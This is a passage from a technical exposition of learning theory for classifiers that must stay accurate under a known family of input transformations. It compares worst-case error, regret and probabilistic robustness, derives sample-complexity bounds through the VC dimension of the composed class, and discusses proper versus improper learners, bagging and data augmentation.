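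The network from the running example that correctly classified 97.9% of the test digits under all 775 maps has a $P$ of about 2.1%, so its $W is at most about 2.1%. For any class containing this network, $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$ is therefore at most roughly 2.1%, apart from sampling error in the test. $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$ cannot increase when the class is enlarged or decrease when the family is enlarged.

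Adding one poorly chosen transformation to the family can make the guarantee worthless. In the earlier example of sixes that turn into nines, every predictor has a worst-case error of at least 1/2 when the family includes the half turn. A predictor that always answers "6" has an error of exactly 1/2 with or without the turn, so if the class contains that predictor, the learner may return it and still meet the guarantee.

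### Regret

The same indifference can arise without any spoiled labels. Montasser and colleagues give an example with two predictors, four maps and these errors:

| | $T_1$ | $T_2$ | $T_3$ | $T_4$ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $h_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With two labels, $h_2$ does no better than random guessing. $h_1$ is better than $h_2$ on three maps and equal on the fourth. But both have a worst-case error of 1/2, which is also $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$, so a learner that minimises worst-case error may return either. If $h_2$ had an error of 0.49 on every map, the learner would have to return it over $h_1$.

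The trouble is that $T_4$ is hard for both predictors and nothing that happens on the easier maps counts. The remedy is to judge each map by its own standard. Let $\mathrm{OPT}_T$ be the lowest error that any member of $H$ has on $T(D)$. The worst-case regret of $h$ is

$$R(h) = \sup_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\big\{\mathrm{err}(h, T(D)) - \mathrm{OPT}_T\big\}.$$

In the example, the best errors on the four maps are 0, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. $h_1$ attains all of them, so its regret is 0 on every map. The regrets of $h_2$ are 1/2, 3/8, 1/4 and 0, so its worst-case regret is 1/2. With equal weights, the average error is also lower for $h_1$ (7/32) than for $h_2$ (1/2), but using an average requires someone to choose the weights.

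*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposed this goal for shifts that reweight the source, and Montasser and colleagues applied it to transformations. In Agarwal and Zhang's example, the task is to guess the mean of one of two distributions, and the penalty is the squared distance between the guess and a number drawn from that distribution. The first distribution always gives 0.1, and the second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner may guess only 0.3 or 0.6.

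| Guess | Penalty, first distribution | Penalty, second distribution | Worst penalty | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Worst-case penalty favours 0.6 over 0.3. But 0.25 of each penalty on the second distribution is the unavoidable noise of a coin toss, and choosing 0.6 lowers the penalty there by 0.03 while raising it on the first distribution by 0.21. Regret excludes the unavoidable noise and favours 0.3.

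Worst-case error can be a better guide than regret. Agarwal and Zhang give a second example with three predictors, one of which is poor by either measure. With the small constant in their example set to 0.01, one of the other two has errors of 0.50 and 0.90 on two distributions, and the other has 0.51 and 0.40. The lowest errors in the class are 0 and 0.40, so their worst-case regrets are 0.50 and 0.51. Minimising regret therefore selects the predictor whose error is one percentage point lower on the first distribution but fifty points higher on the second. Minimising worst-case error selects the other, which Agarwal and Zhang call "arguably the right choice".

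The two goals are connected by a simple inequality. A predictor's error on any map is at most its worst-case regret plus the best error on that map, and no $\mathrm{OPT}_T$ exceeds $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$, because choosing a predictor for one map is easier than choosing one for all of them. Hence

$$W(h) \le \mathrm{OPT}_\infty + R(h).$$

A predictor with a regret of one percentage point is therefore within one point of the best achievable worst-case error. The converse is false, and the coin-tossing $h_2$ is a counterexample. The inequality is of little use when every predictor in the class has high regret, as in Agarwal and Zhang's second example.

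Regret subtracts $\mathrm{OPT}_T$, the error of the best predictor built for the map $T$ alone, so it removes only the error that such a specialist would also have. If a mask hides the only dent on 2% of parcels, and the best specialist for masked pictures misses all of those dents and nothing else, regret subtracts the 2%. Regret leaves in the errors from confusing sixes and nines, because one specialist can read upright digits perfectly and another can read inverted ones perfectly. $\mathrm{OPT}_T$ is therefore zero for both maps, and the regret equals the error.

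To minimize regret, the learner must estimate $\mathrm{OPT}_T$ for every map. In the running example, this means training 775 specialists before comparing any candidates, and the running time of Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm also grows in proportion to the number of distributions. Imperfect training biases the estimates. If the specialist for a map reaches an error of 6% when 4% is possible, the learner underestimates every predictor's regret on that map by two percentage points and gives the map too little weight. The number of examples needed is less of a problem, since Montasser and colleagues' bound for regret has the same form as their bound for worst-case error.

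Whether regret is worth this drawback depends on the consequences of a mistake. A warehouse that loses the same amount on every misjudged parcel has reason to use raw error, even in conditions where no classifier could do well. Regret makes more sense when no classifier can do well under some maps and the learner would otherwise neglect the rest.

### Between the average and the worst case

Several proposals forgive a predictor a small share of failures. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count an input as a mistake only if more than a share $\rho$ of the changes to it cause an error. In the notation of maps, they minimise

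$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\Pr_{T\sim\mu}\big[h(T(x)) \neq y\big] > \rho\,\Big].$$

With 775 equally weighted maps and $\rho = 0.01$, an input may fail under up to seven maps and still count as correct. With $\rho = 0$, the formula gives $P(h)$ again.

Their experiments show how far the goals can pull apart in practice. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 8/255. These are the percentages of test photographs that four of the classifiers got right:

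| Training method | Unchanged | Random changes, on average | At least 99% of random changes | Attacker who sees the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Randomly changed copies | 94.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 1.1 |
| Against an attacker | 84.4 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8 | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

Training against an attacker lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs by ten points. The new method avoided nearly all of that loss and did best by the 99% measure, but it was the weakest of the four methods against an attacker. The experiment did not measure error under the worst fixed change, so it does not show how the methods would rank by $W$.

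Robey and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why requiring robustness to most changes, rather than all of them, can add so little error. They consider two classes that form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, and a linear classifier that must withstand changes up to a fixed length. The extra error from this requirement shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any fixed $\rho$ above zero, but does not shrink for $\rho = 0$. In high dimensions, a random change is almost perpendicular to the one direction that affects the classifier's output, so nearly all changes are harmless and only a few deliberately chosen ones cause errors.

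For a sagging bracket, however, ignoring errors on 1% of the maps can be a serious mistake. Suppose a predictor misclassifies every parcel at one of 775 camera positions and none at the others. It is wrong on each parcel under only 0.13% of the maps, so it gets a perfect score by the 99% measure, but it will always be wrong if the bracket settles at that position.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes a method that minimises a quantile of the error across whole distributions. Applied to maps, this means leaving out the worst few and minimising the largest error on the rest, so it has the same blind spot. A related goal is to meet a fixed acceptable error on as many maps as possible, which is suitable when it is unclear which maps matter.

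The hard cut-off at $\rho$ also has a theoretical problem. For every $\rho$ below 1, Raman and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 and a family for which no proper learner succeeds. Their first remedy is to replace the cut-off with a slope. If the predictor fails on an input under a share $p$ of the maps, the input counts as $\min(p/\rho, 1)$ of a mistake, so with $\rho = 5\%$, an input that fails under 2% of the maps counts as 0.4. Minimising this loss on the training data then works for every class of finite VC dimension. Their second remedy is to keep the cut-off and compare the learner with the best predictor under a stricter cut-off $\rho^* < \rho$. The number of examples their bound requires grows roughly as $1/(\rho - \rho^*)^2$, so halving the gap about quadruples it.

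The survey *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) covers measures based on the proportion of changes that a model withstands, and notes that most robustness research still concentrates on the worst case. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train on harmful changes but give the most extreme ones less weight. Each altered picture has a weight proportional to $e^{-c\,\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on it and $c$ is a positive constant. With $c = 1$, two pictures with losses of 0.5 and 3 get weights of about 92% and 8%. A learner concerned with the worst map would instead give more weight to the pictures with higher loss. Their experiments show consistent gains in the share of random changes that the classifier withstands.

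Another line of work keeps every map in the test and relaxes only the comparison. In learning with *tolerance*, the learner is tested on all changes up to some size but compared with the best predictor for slightly larger ones. For rotations, the learner might be tested at up to 30 degrees and compared with the best predictor for 33. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gives simple, almost proper learners for this setting, with sample sizes that grow roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. It also shows that a fully proper learner can fail even for a class of VC dimension 1. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) derives another guarantee with tolerance from a result about examples that arrive one at a time. Unlike a goal that allows failure on 1% of the maps, tolerance counts every camera position, although the error it guarantees can be higher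 if the extra three degrees make the task much harder.

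## How many training examples the guarantee needs

A learner that wants a worst-case error close to the best achievable one has an obvious rule to follow. It applies every map in the family to every training example, works out each predictor's training error under each map, and returns the predictor whose largest training error is smallest:

$$\hat h \in \arg\min_{h\in H}\ \max_{T\in\mathcal T}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf 1[h(T(x_i))\neq y_i].$$

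Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The rule works if these training errors are accurate for all predictors and all maps at once. Montasser and colleagues proved how many examples are enough for that.

### Treating "T, then h" as one predictor

The proof starts from the earlier identity $\mathrm{err}(h, T(D)) = \mathrm{err}(h\circ T, D)$. The *composed class* $H\circ\mathcal T$ contains the predictor $h\circ T$ for every $h$ in $H$ and every $T$ in $\mathcal T$. The learner then has to estimate the errors of many predictors on one distribution, $D$, instead of errors on many distributions. Classical learning theory already covers this problem.

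The classical result is called uniform convergence. Let $v$ be the VC dimension of the composed class. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ examples, every predictor in the composed class has a training error within

$$\alpha = c\,\sqrt{\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

of its true error, where $c$ is a universal constant.

Suppose the sample is one of these good ones. Write $\widehat W(h)$ for the largest training error of $h$ over the family, and let $h^*$ be a predictor in $H$ whose worst-case error is $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$. (If no predictor attains it exactly, one that comes very close will do.) Then

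$$W(\hat h)\ \le\ \widehat W(\hat h)+\alpha\ \le\ \widehat W(h^*)+\alpha\ \le\ W(h^*)+2\alpha\ =\ \mathrm{OPT}_\infty+2\alpha.$$

The first and third inequalities hold because changing each of a predictor's error rates by at most $\alpha$ changes the largest of them by at most $\alpha$. The second holds because the rule chose $\hat h$ to minimize $\widehat W$. The proof doesn't require identifying the worst map on the sample or the worst map on $D$, which may be different.

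Setting $2\alpha=\varepsilon$ and solving for $m$ gives the main bound:

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

If some predictor in $H$ makes no errors under any map, $\varepsilon^2$ improves to $\varepsilon$, at the price of a factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ on $v$.

This formula is hard to evaluate because its constant is unknown, but the calculation is explicit for a finite class. Suppose $H$ contains 1,000 predictors. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of one fixed predictor differs from its true error by more than $\alpha$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\alpha^2}$. The 775 maps of the running example make 775,000 pairs of predictor and map. With about 86,200 examples, there is less than a 5% chance that the training error of any pair is off by more than one percentage point. Without transformations, the same calculation gives about 53,000 examples,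 so guarding against all 775 maps raises the requirement by 63%.

For infinite classes, the guarantee depends on $v$, which can be far larger than the VC dimension of $H$. If $H$ contains only the predictor "+ if $x\ge 0$" and the family contains every function from numbers to numbers, the composed class can label any set of inputs in any way, so $v$ is infinite. But a learner with only one predictor to choose from needs no data, so a finite $v$ is sufficient for learning but not necessary.

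### Families with finitely many maps

When the family has $k$ maps, counting labellings gives a bound on $v$. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $n\ge d$ inputs in at most $(en/d)^d$ different ways, which is the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma. For one fixed map $T$, the predictors $h\circ T$ label $x_1,\dots,x_n$ exactly as the predictors $h$ label $T(x_1),\dots,T(x_n)$, so the lemma applies to them too. With $k$ maps, the composed class produces at most $k\,(en/d)^d$ labellings. To label the $n$ inputs in every possible way it would need $2^n$, so $v$ cannot exceed the largest $n$ for which

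$$n \le \log_2 k + d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{en}{d}\right).$$

This gives $v = O(d+\log k)$. For a class of VC dimension 10, the inequality produces these limits:

| Family | Number of maps | Composed dimension at most |
|---|---|---|
| A single map | 1 | 30 |
| The running example | 775 | 46 |
| Ordered pairs of those maps | up to 600,625 | 59 |
| All reorderings of 18 bits | about $6.4\times10^{15}$ | 100 |

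A single map cannot raise the dimension above 10, so the 30 in the first row is an artifact of the simplified formula. Using the exact count of labellings, $\sum_{i\le d}\binom{n}{i}$, lowers the first two limits to 10 and 39.

The same counting gives a larger limit if the opponent may pick a map for each input instead of committing to one map. Whether $h$ withstands all $k$ maps on $n$ examples then depends on its labels for up to $kn$ transformed inputs, so the count is $(ekn/d)^d$ instead of $k\,(en/d)^d$. For $d=10$ and $k=775$, the limit rises from 46 to 149. This agrees with a bound that *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* credits to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, in which the number of examples grows like $d\log k$.

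### When each distribution needs its own sample

A sample requirement that grows only with the logarithm of $k$ is unusually small. In *multi-distribution learning*, by contrast, the learner faces $k$ distributions with no known maps between them. It can choose which distribution to draw each labelled example from as it goes, and must find a single predictor whose largest error across the distributions is close to the best possible. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) posed the number of examples this takes as an open problem, with a known lower bound of order $(d+k\ln k)/\varepsilon^2$. Within months, *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gave an algorithm that needs about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*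 (2023) independently proved a similar bound with a slightly larger extra factor.

So the number of examples needed must grow linearly in $k$. If 775 cameras photograph unrelated kinds of goods, examples from one camera don't help estimate a predictor's error on another, so the learner must sample from all of them. With $d=10$, $d+k$ is 785, while $d+\log_2 k$ is about 20, so known transformations reduce the number of examples by a factor of about 40, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

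The learner needs fewer labelled examples in the transformation setting because it knows that all the target distributions derive from one source, can compute the maps that produce them, and knows that the maps leave labels unchanged. One labelled photograph then yields 775 labelled examples, whereas in multi-distribution learning the learner must collect each of the 775 separately. Montasser and colleagues accordingly attribute the reduction to the extra information and don't present it as an improvement on the more general problem. If the cameras differ in ways that nobody can write down as maps, the number of examples needed again grows linearly with the number of distributions.

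The number of examples needed also depends on the kind of predictor the learner returns. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues returns a random mixture, which picks a member of $H$ at random for each prediction. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a learner that must return one fixed member of $H$ can need on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples. For $d=10$ and $k=775$, this raises the numerator from 785 to 7,750. With known maps, the rule at the start of this section returns a fixed member of $H$ without needing these extra examples.

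Cleaner labels do not remove the dependence on $k$ either. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, studied distributions that share one ideal classifier in $H$, where noise corrupts each label with a probability bounded below one half. For a single distribution with a fixed noise level, about $d/\varepsilon$ examples suffice, which raises the hope of about $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ for $k$ of them. They proved that the cost is instead of order

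$$\frac d\varepsilon + k\cdot\min\left\{\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\ \frac d\varepsilon\right\},$$

even when the learner may return a different predictor for each distribution. The obstacle is checking. If a quarter of all labels are wrong, a perfect classifier has a measured error of 25%, and telling it apart from one at 26% takes on the order of $1/0.01^2=10{,}000$ examples from that distribution. The alternative is to learn that distribution separately, which for $d=10$ takes on the order of 1,000. A learner with known maps also has to check its predictor under every map, but it can reuse the same examples each time.

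### Maps computed by networks, and maps on bit strings

Counting maps is useless for an infinite family, but the structure of the maps can still limit $v$. Suppose both the maps and the predictors are ReLU networks, which alternate multiplication by a matrix with a step that replaces negative numbers by zero. Then "first $T$, then $h$" is simply a deeper network. Montasser and colleagues apply a 2019 bound by Bartlett and others on the VC dimension of such networks. If the predictors have $L_H$ layers and $P_H$ weights, and the maps have $L_T$ layers and $P_T$ weights, then

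$$v = O\big((L_H+L_T)\,P\log P\big),\qquad P=P_H+P_T.$$

For example, if the predictors have 10 layers and a million weights, and the maps have 5 layers and 100,000 weights, the bound is only about two thirds higher than for the predictors alone, even though there are infinitely many such maps. The depth contributes a factor of 1.5 and the weights a factor of 1.1. The bound doesn't depend on whether the maps preserve labels, and a family this flexible will contain many that don't.

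The other case concerns strings of $p$ bits, which serve as a test bed for reasoning tasks such as logic and arithmetic. A map on such strings consists of $p$ functions, one for each output bit. Let $\mathcal T_i$ be the class of functions that the family uses for bit $i$. Montasser and colleagues show that

$$v \le O(\log p)\left(d+\sum_{i=1}^p \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal T_i)\right).$$

There are only finitely many maps on $p$-bit strings, so the counting bound also applies, and it is tighter for small families. For example, the family of all reorderings of the bits has $p!$ maps, so the counting bound adds about $p\log p$ to the dimension, while the formula above adds about $p\log^2 p$.

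The formula gives a smaller bound than counting maps when there are very many maps but each output bit follows a simple rule. Suppose each output bit is 1 when a weighted sum of the input bits exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The class of such rules has VC dimension $p+1$, so the sum of the VC dimensions over the $p$ output bits is about $p^2$, and the bound on $v$ is of order $(d+p^2)\log p$. The number of different rules on $p$ bits has a logarithm of order $p^2$, so counting maps would add a term of order $p^3$. Neither bound covers problems longer than those in training, since every map here keeps the length of the string.

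### Linear maps can cost nothing

For linear maps, the dimension sometimes does not grow at all. Suppose every predictor in $H$ has the form $h(x)=f(Wx)$, where $W$ may be any matrix of a given size and $f$ comes from a fixed class $F$. In a neural network, $W$ is the first layer and $f$ is everything after it. If $T$ is linear, then

$$h(T(x)) = f\big(W(Tx)\big) = f\big((WT)\,x\big).$$

The matrix $WT$ has the same size as $W$, so $h\circ T$ is also in $H$. This holds for every linear $T$, so $H\circ\mathcal T$ is contained in $H$ and $v\le d$.

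The three-pixel row $(a,b,c)$ from the earlier examples illustrates this. Suppose a predictor answers "+" when the third pixel is brighter than the first, so $W=(-1,\,0,\,1)$. Shifting the row to the right gives $(0,a,b)$, and the predictor now answers "+" when $b>0$. The predictor with $W=(0,\,1,\,0)$ gives the same answer on the original row, and this $W$ is the product of $(-1,0,1)$ and the shift matrix.

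A linear classifier on 28-by-28 pictures labels a picture "+" when a weighted sum of its pixels is positive. Together, these classifiers have VC dimension 784. Composing them with the 775 rotations and shifts doesn't change the dimension. Neither would composing them with all linear maps at once, including every mask and blur.

One condition on this result is that the second stage $f$ must come from a limited class. Montasser and colleagues let $f$ be any function, which makes their lemma true but uninformative. Given any finite set of distinct inputs, some single row of weights maps them to distinct numbers, and an unrestricted $f$ can give those numbers any labels. The VC dimension of $H$ is therefore infinite, and so is the lemma's upper bound. Their proof works without change if $f$ comes from a fixed class $F$, such as the functions that the remaining layers of a given network can compute.

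Fixed noise also needs a bias term, meaning a constant vector $b$ that the first layer adds. For an affine map $T(x)=Ax+u$,

$$W(Ax+u)+b = (WA)\,x+(Wu+b),$$

which is again a matrix times $x$ plus a constant. Without a bias the class can grow. On the number line, the predictors "+ if $wx\ge0$" have VC dimension 1. Adding a constant to $x$ first turns them into "+ if $w(x+u)\ge0$", and these can put the boundary anywhere and "+" on either side of it. They can label any two points in all four ways, so the dimension rises to 2. Most neural networks have a bias in the first layer, so this condition is usually harmless. Clipping, fog and JPEG compression, by contrast, are not affine, and the argument doesn't cover them at all.

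### Networks with shared weights

Montasser and colleagues write that the linear result also applies to convolutional networks and transformers. The proof does not support this, because it needs a first layer that can be any matrix, and these architectures reuse the same few weights across the whole input. For example, a convolution with a filter of width 1 multiplies every pixel by the same number $c$, so on a three-pixel row its matrix has $(c,c,c)$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A mask that blacks out the middle pixel changes the diagonal to $(c,0,c)$. No convolution treats the middle pixel differently from its neighbours, so the composed predictor is outside the class. Many transformers for images have the same problem, since they cut the picture into patches and multiply each patch by the same matrix, and a mask over one patch changes the matrix for that patch alone.

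The class can then grow a great deal. One example is a tiny convolutional network on 784 pixels that multiplies every pixel by $c$, adds up the results, and outputs "+" if the sum is positive. Its VC dimension is 1, because two pictures whose pixel totals have the same sign always get the same label, and two whose totals have opposite signs can never both be "+". If the family contains every mask, the composed class can label 784 pictures in every possible way when each has a single lit pixel in a different place. With $c=1$, a mask that keeps the lit pixels of some of these pictures and blacks out the rest gives "+" for the first group and "−" for the others. The VC dimension therefore rises from 1 to 784, even though every mask is linear.

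Two weaker bounds remain. The count for finite families does not depend on the form of the predictors, so $v=O(d+\log k)$ still holds. For a large network, the exact count of labellings shows that 775 maps can raise the dimension to at most slightly more than twice its original value. The other bound comes from a larger class $H'$, which replaces the convolution with an arbitrary matrix that has the same numbers of inputs and outputs. The linear argument applies to $H'$, so the composed class lies inside $H'$ and $v\le\mathrm{VC}(H')$. In the example with masks this gives exactly 784. For a real network, though, this bound can be very large, because $H'$ can have many more weights than the original class. Sixteen filters of 3 by 3 pixels on a 28-by-28 picture have 144 weights, and an unrestricted matrix in their place has about 8.5 million.

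Some linear maps can be combined with a convolution to give another convolution. For example, a 3-by-3 blur followed by a 3-by-3 filter is equivalent to a single 5-by-5 filter, so the network must allow filters of that size. Whether linear maps increase the number of training examples a convolutional network needs for the guarantee therefore depends on the maps.

### What the linear result does not buy

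Allowing all linear maps requires no extra examples, but it can make the guarantee weak. The map that sends every picture to solid black is linear, so adding it to the family leaves the dimension at $d$. A predictor must give the same answer for every black picture, so its error under this map is at least the share of the rarer class, and therefore so is $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$. This lower bound is 10% if 10% of parcels are damaged, and one half if the classes are equally common. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees little, as with the half turn that confuses sixes and nines. The map $T(x)=-x$ has the same effect for linear classifiers without a bias, because it reverses every answer except on inputs exactly at the boundary.

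The bounds are also too large to use directly for modern models. Without its constant, the bound for a linear classifier on 784 pixels requires $784/0.05^2\approx314{,}000$ examples to come within five percentage points of the optimum, while MNIST has 60,000 training images. For the 10-layer network with a million weights, depth times weights times the logarithm of the weights is about 138 million, and dividing by $0.05^2$ gives about 55 billion examples. Networks of this size learn from far fewer examples, so VC dimension does not explain their success.

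That weakens the practical reading of the linear result, which shows that a pessimistic bound for learning under all linear maps is no larger than a pessimistic bound for learning under none. A real network could well need more photographs to handle rotations than it would without them, and this would not contradict any theorem here. The bounds are more informative about simple classes where $d$ is small, and about how the number of examples needed grows, for instance that doubling the number of maps adds little.

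### A lower bound for learners that stay inside the class

A large $v$ does not always make learning hard, but Montasser and colleagues showed that the upper bound is not loose in general for proper learners, which must return a member of $H$. For every $r$, they built a class of VC dimension 1 and a family of maps such that the composed class has dimension at least $r$ and any proper learner needs on the order of $r$ examples.

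The case $r=2$ has six inputs, $x_1,\dots,x_6$. Each of the 15 pairs $P$ of inputs has its own map $T_P$ and predictor $h_P$. $T_P$ sends the six inputs to six new points that no other map uses. $h_P$ outputs "+" everywhere except at the two points to which $T_P$ sends the members of $P$.

This class has VC dimension 1. For the class to label two points in every way, some predictor would have to output "−" on both, so both would be exceptional points of the same $h_P$. But every other predictor outputs "+" on both, so no predictor gives the two points different labels.

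Suppose a pair $P$ is chosen and hidden from the learner. The source distribution is uniform over the four inputs outside $P$, and the label is always "+". The predictor $h_P$ makes no errors under any map, because its two exceptional points come from inputs that never occur. Any other predictor $h_Q$ is wrong under its own map $T_Q$ on each member of $Q$ that lies outside $P$. To do well, a proper learner therefore has to guess which inputs never occur.

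Suppose the secret pair is $\{x_5,x_6\}$ and the learner sees two examples, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It can rule these two out, which leaves six possible pairs among $x_3,\dots,x_6$, all equally likely. Whichever it picks, the result is:

| Overlap with the secret pair | Probability | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Both members | 1/6 | 0 |
| One member | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| None | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The average is 25%. If both draws give the same input, which happens with probability 1/4, the learner has even less information and the average rises to 30%. The learner must see all four possible inputs to identify the pair with certainty, which takes 8.3 draws on average.

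The general construction has $3r$ inputs, with one map and one predictor for each set of $r$ inputs. One of these sets is secret, and the source is uniform over the $2r$ inputs outside it. After $r$ examples, at least $r$ of those $2r$ inputs remain unseen, and the learner cannot distinguish them from the members of the secret set. For some secret set, the learner's expected worst-case error is therefore at least 1/4, and with probability at least 1/7 the error exceeds 1/8. The logarithm of the number of maps grows in proportion to $r$, so the $\log k$ in the finite-family bound can be unavoidable for proper learners.

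The example is hard for a proper learner, however, because $H$ excludes the predictor that always answers "+". That predictor has no errors under any map, whatever the secret set, so a learner could return it without seeing any data, but every member of $H$ has exceptional points. Adding it to $H$ keeps the VC dimension at 1 and the composed dimension at least $r$, yet lets a proper learner succeed without any data. The rule that minimises the largest training error might still fail, since $h_Q$ also has no training errors when $Q$ avoids the observed inputs, and the rule does not favour the constant predictor in a tie.

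The design goes back to Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. Their opponent sees each input and may move it anywhere within a fixed distance. The inputs lie so far apart that these neighbourhoods don't overlap. Each predictor answers "−" only at a few points inside some of the neighbourhoods, and no two predictors share any of these points. A proper learner again has to guess which neighbourhoods are safe, and the same probabilities of 1/7 and 1/8 appear. Joining the classes for all sample sizes then gives the single class, mentioned earlier, on which every proper learner fails. The 2024 construction replaces the neighbourhoods with maps, which extends the result to an opponent who commits to one map in advance.

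### Learners that may leave the class

In the 15-predictor example, a learner can find the constant predictor without knowing it in advance, by taking a majority vote of any three different predictors in $H$. No two members of $H$ share an exceptional point, so at most one of the three outputs "−" at any point, and the majority is always "+".

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* turns this into a general method. The learner draws many random samples, with replacement, from its training data. For each sample, it finds a predictor in $H$ that makes no mistakes on any transformed copy of that sample, and it returns the majority vote of these predictors. The argument for why this works is similar to the one for the composed class. Fix any rule $\phi$ that assigns to each input one of its transformed versions. Because $\phi$ is fixed, the predictors $h\circ\phi$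 have VC dimension at most $d$, and ordinary theory shows that a fitted predictor rarely errs on $\phi(x)$. Now let $\phi$ choose, for each input, the transformed version that the largest share of all possible fitted predictors misclassify. This rule depends on the distribution of fitted predictors, not on any particular one, so the theory still applies. For most inputs, then, only a small share of the predictors misclassify even the worst transformed version, and the majority vote is correct.

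For any family, $O\big((d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon\big)$ examples are enough for the vote to have a small $P$ and therefore a small $W$. The method requires a predictor in $H$ with $P(h)=0$. For a finite or countable family, this is no stronger than requiring $W(h)=0$, because if each map causes errors with probability zero, so do countably many maps together. So if some predictor in $H$ makes no errors under any of the 775 maps, an improper learner can achieve a bound without the $\log k$ term. For uncountable families, such as rotations by every real angle, $W(h)=0$ does not always imply $P(h)=0$, as the earlier example of points on a circle showed.

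Using fewer examples takes more computation, because the number of voters grows with the *dual VC dimension* $d^*$, the largest number of predictors for which every possible pattern of answers occurs on some input. In the 15-predictor example, $d^*$ is 1 because no input makes two predictors answer "−" together. For linear classifiers it equals $d$, but in the worst case it is $2^{d+1}-1$, or 2,047 for $d=10$. The same paper proves that for some classes $H$, a learner that can access $H$ only by fitting its members needs at least $d^*$ fits, however many examples it has.

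The improvement does not carry over when every predictor in $H$ makes some errors. The paper's bound for that case compares the vote with the lowest $P$ in the class, which can be much higher than $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$. In the earlier example with ten pictures and ten maps, the lowest $P$ was 30% and the lowest $W$ was 10%. The bound guarantees the vote a worst-case error of about 30%, while the rule that minimises the largest training error is guaranteed about 10%, given enough examples for the composed class. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 paper determines whether an improper learner could reach 10% with a number of examples that depends only on $d$.

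## Training on transformed copies of the data

Standard training software takes one set of labelled examples and looks for a predictor with few errors on the set as a whole. It doesn't minimise the largest training error over the family of transformations. *Data augmentation* is a way to use the family with this software. The learner adds transformed copies of its training examples, gives each copy the label of the original example, and trains on the enlarged set.

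### One call on the enlarged set

In the full version of the procedure, the learner applies every map to every training input, which gives the set

$$\mathcal T(S)=\{(T(x_i),\,y_i) : i=1,\dots,m,\ T\in\mathcal T\},$$

and then runs ERM on it once. With the 775 maps of the running example, the 60,000 training digits of MNIST become 46.5 million.

Montasser and colleagues show that this single call achieves a low worst-case error if some predictor in $H$ makes no errors under any map. That predictor makes no errors on the enlarged set, so the predictor $\hat h$ that ERM returns makes none either. For every map $T$, the composed predictor $\hat h\circ T$ therefore makes no errors on the original examples. With enough examples, it is very probable that every composed predictor that fits them all has a true error of at most $\varepsilon$, so $\mathrm{err}(\hat h,T(D))\le\varepsilon$ for every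 $T$. The earlier composed-class bound for the case of a perfect predictor gives the number of examples needed.

A class of 1,000 predictors gives 775,000 pairs of predictor and map. A pair with a true error above 1% fits all $m$ examples with probability at most $0.99^m$, so with about 1,660 examples the chance that any such pair fits them all is below 5%. The earlier calculation, which did not assume a perfect predictor, required about 86,200 examples to estimate every error to within one percentage point. Here $m$ counts only the original photographs. The enlarged set has almost 1.3 million pictures, but the 775 copies of one photograph are not independent, and the bound does not count them as extra examples.

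The learner doesn't have to know beforehand that a perfect predictor exists. If training ends with no errors on the enlarged set, the guarantee holds, because the argument covers every predictor that makes no errors on that set. If errors remain, either the class has no perfect predictor or the training program failed to find one. For a neural network, the training program only approximates ERM. If the class has no perfect predictor, a single call to ERM minimises the average error over the maps but can leave a high error on one of them, so the next section uses a different method.

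An enlarged set of 46.5 million pictures may be too big for one call to ERM. Montasser and colleagues point out that boosting can replace that call with many smaller ones. The learner draws a small sample from the enlarged set, with size proportional to the VC dimension of $H$, and runs ERM on it. It then gives more weight to the copies that the resulting predictor got wrong, draws again, and repeats. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the predictors. The number of calls grows only with the logarithm of the size of the enlarged set. By the standard analysis, if each predictor has a weighted error of at most one third, 318 rounds are enough for the vote to classify all 46.5 million pictures correctly. But the vote may lie outside $H$, and the learner has to store and run 318 predictors.

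### Accuracy on the source

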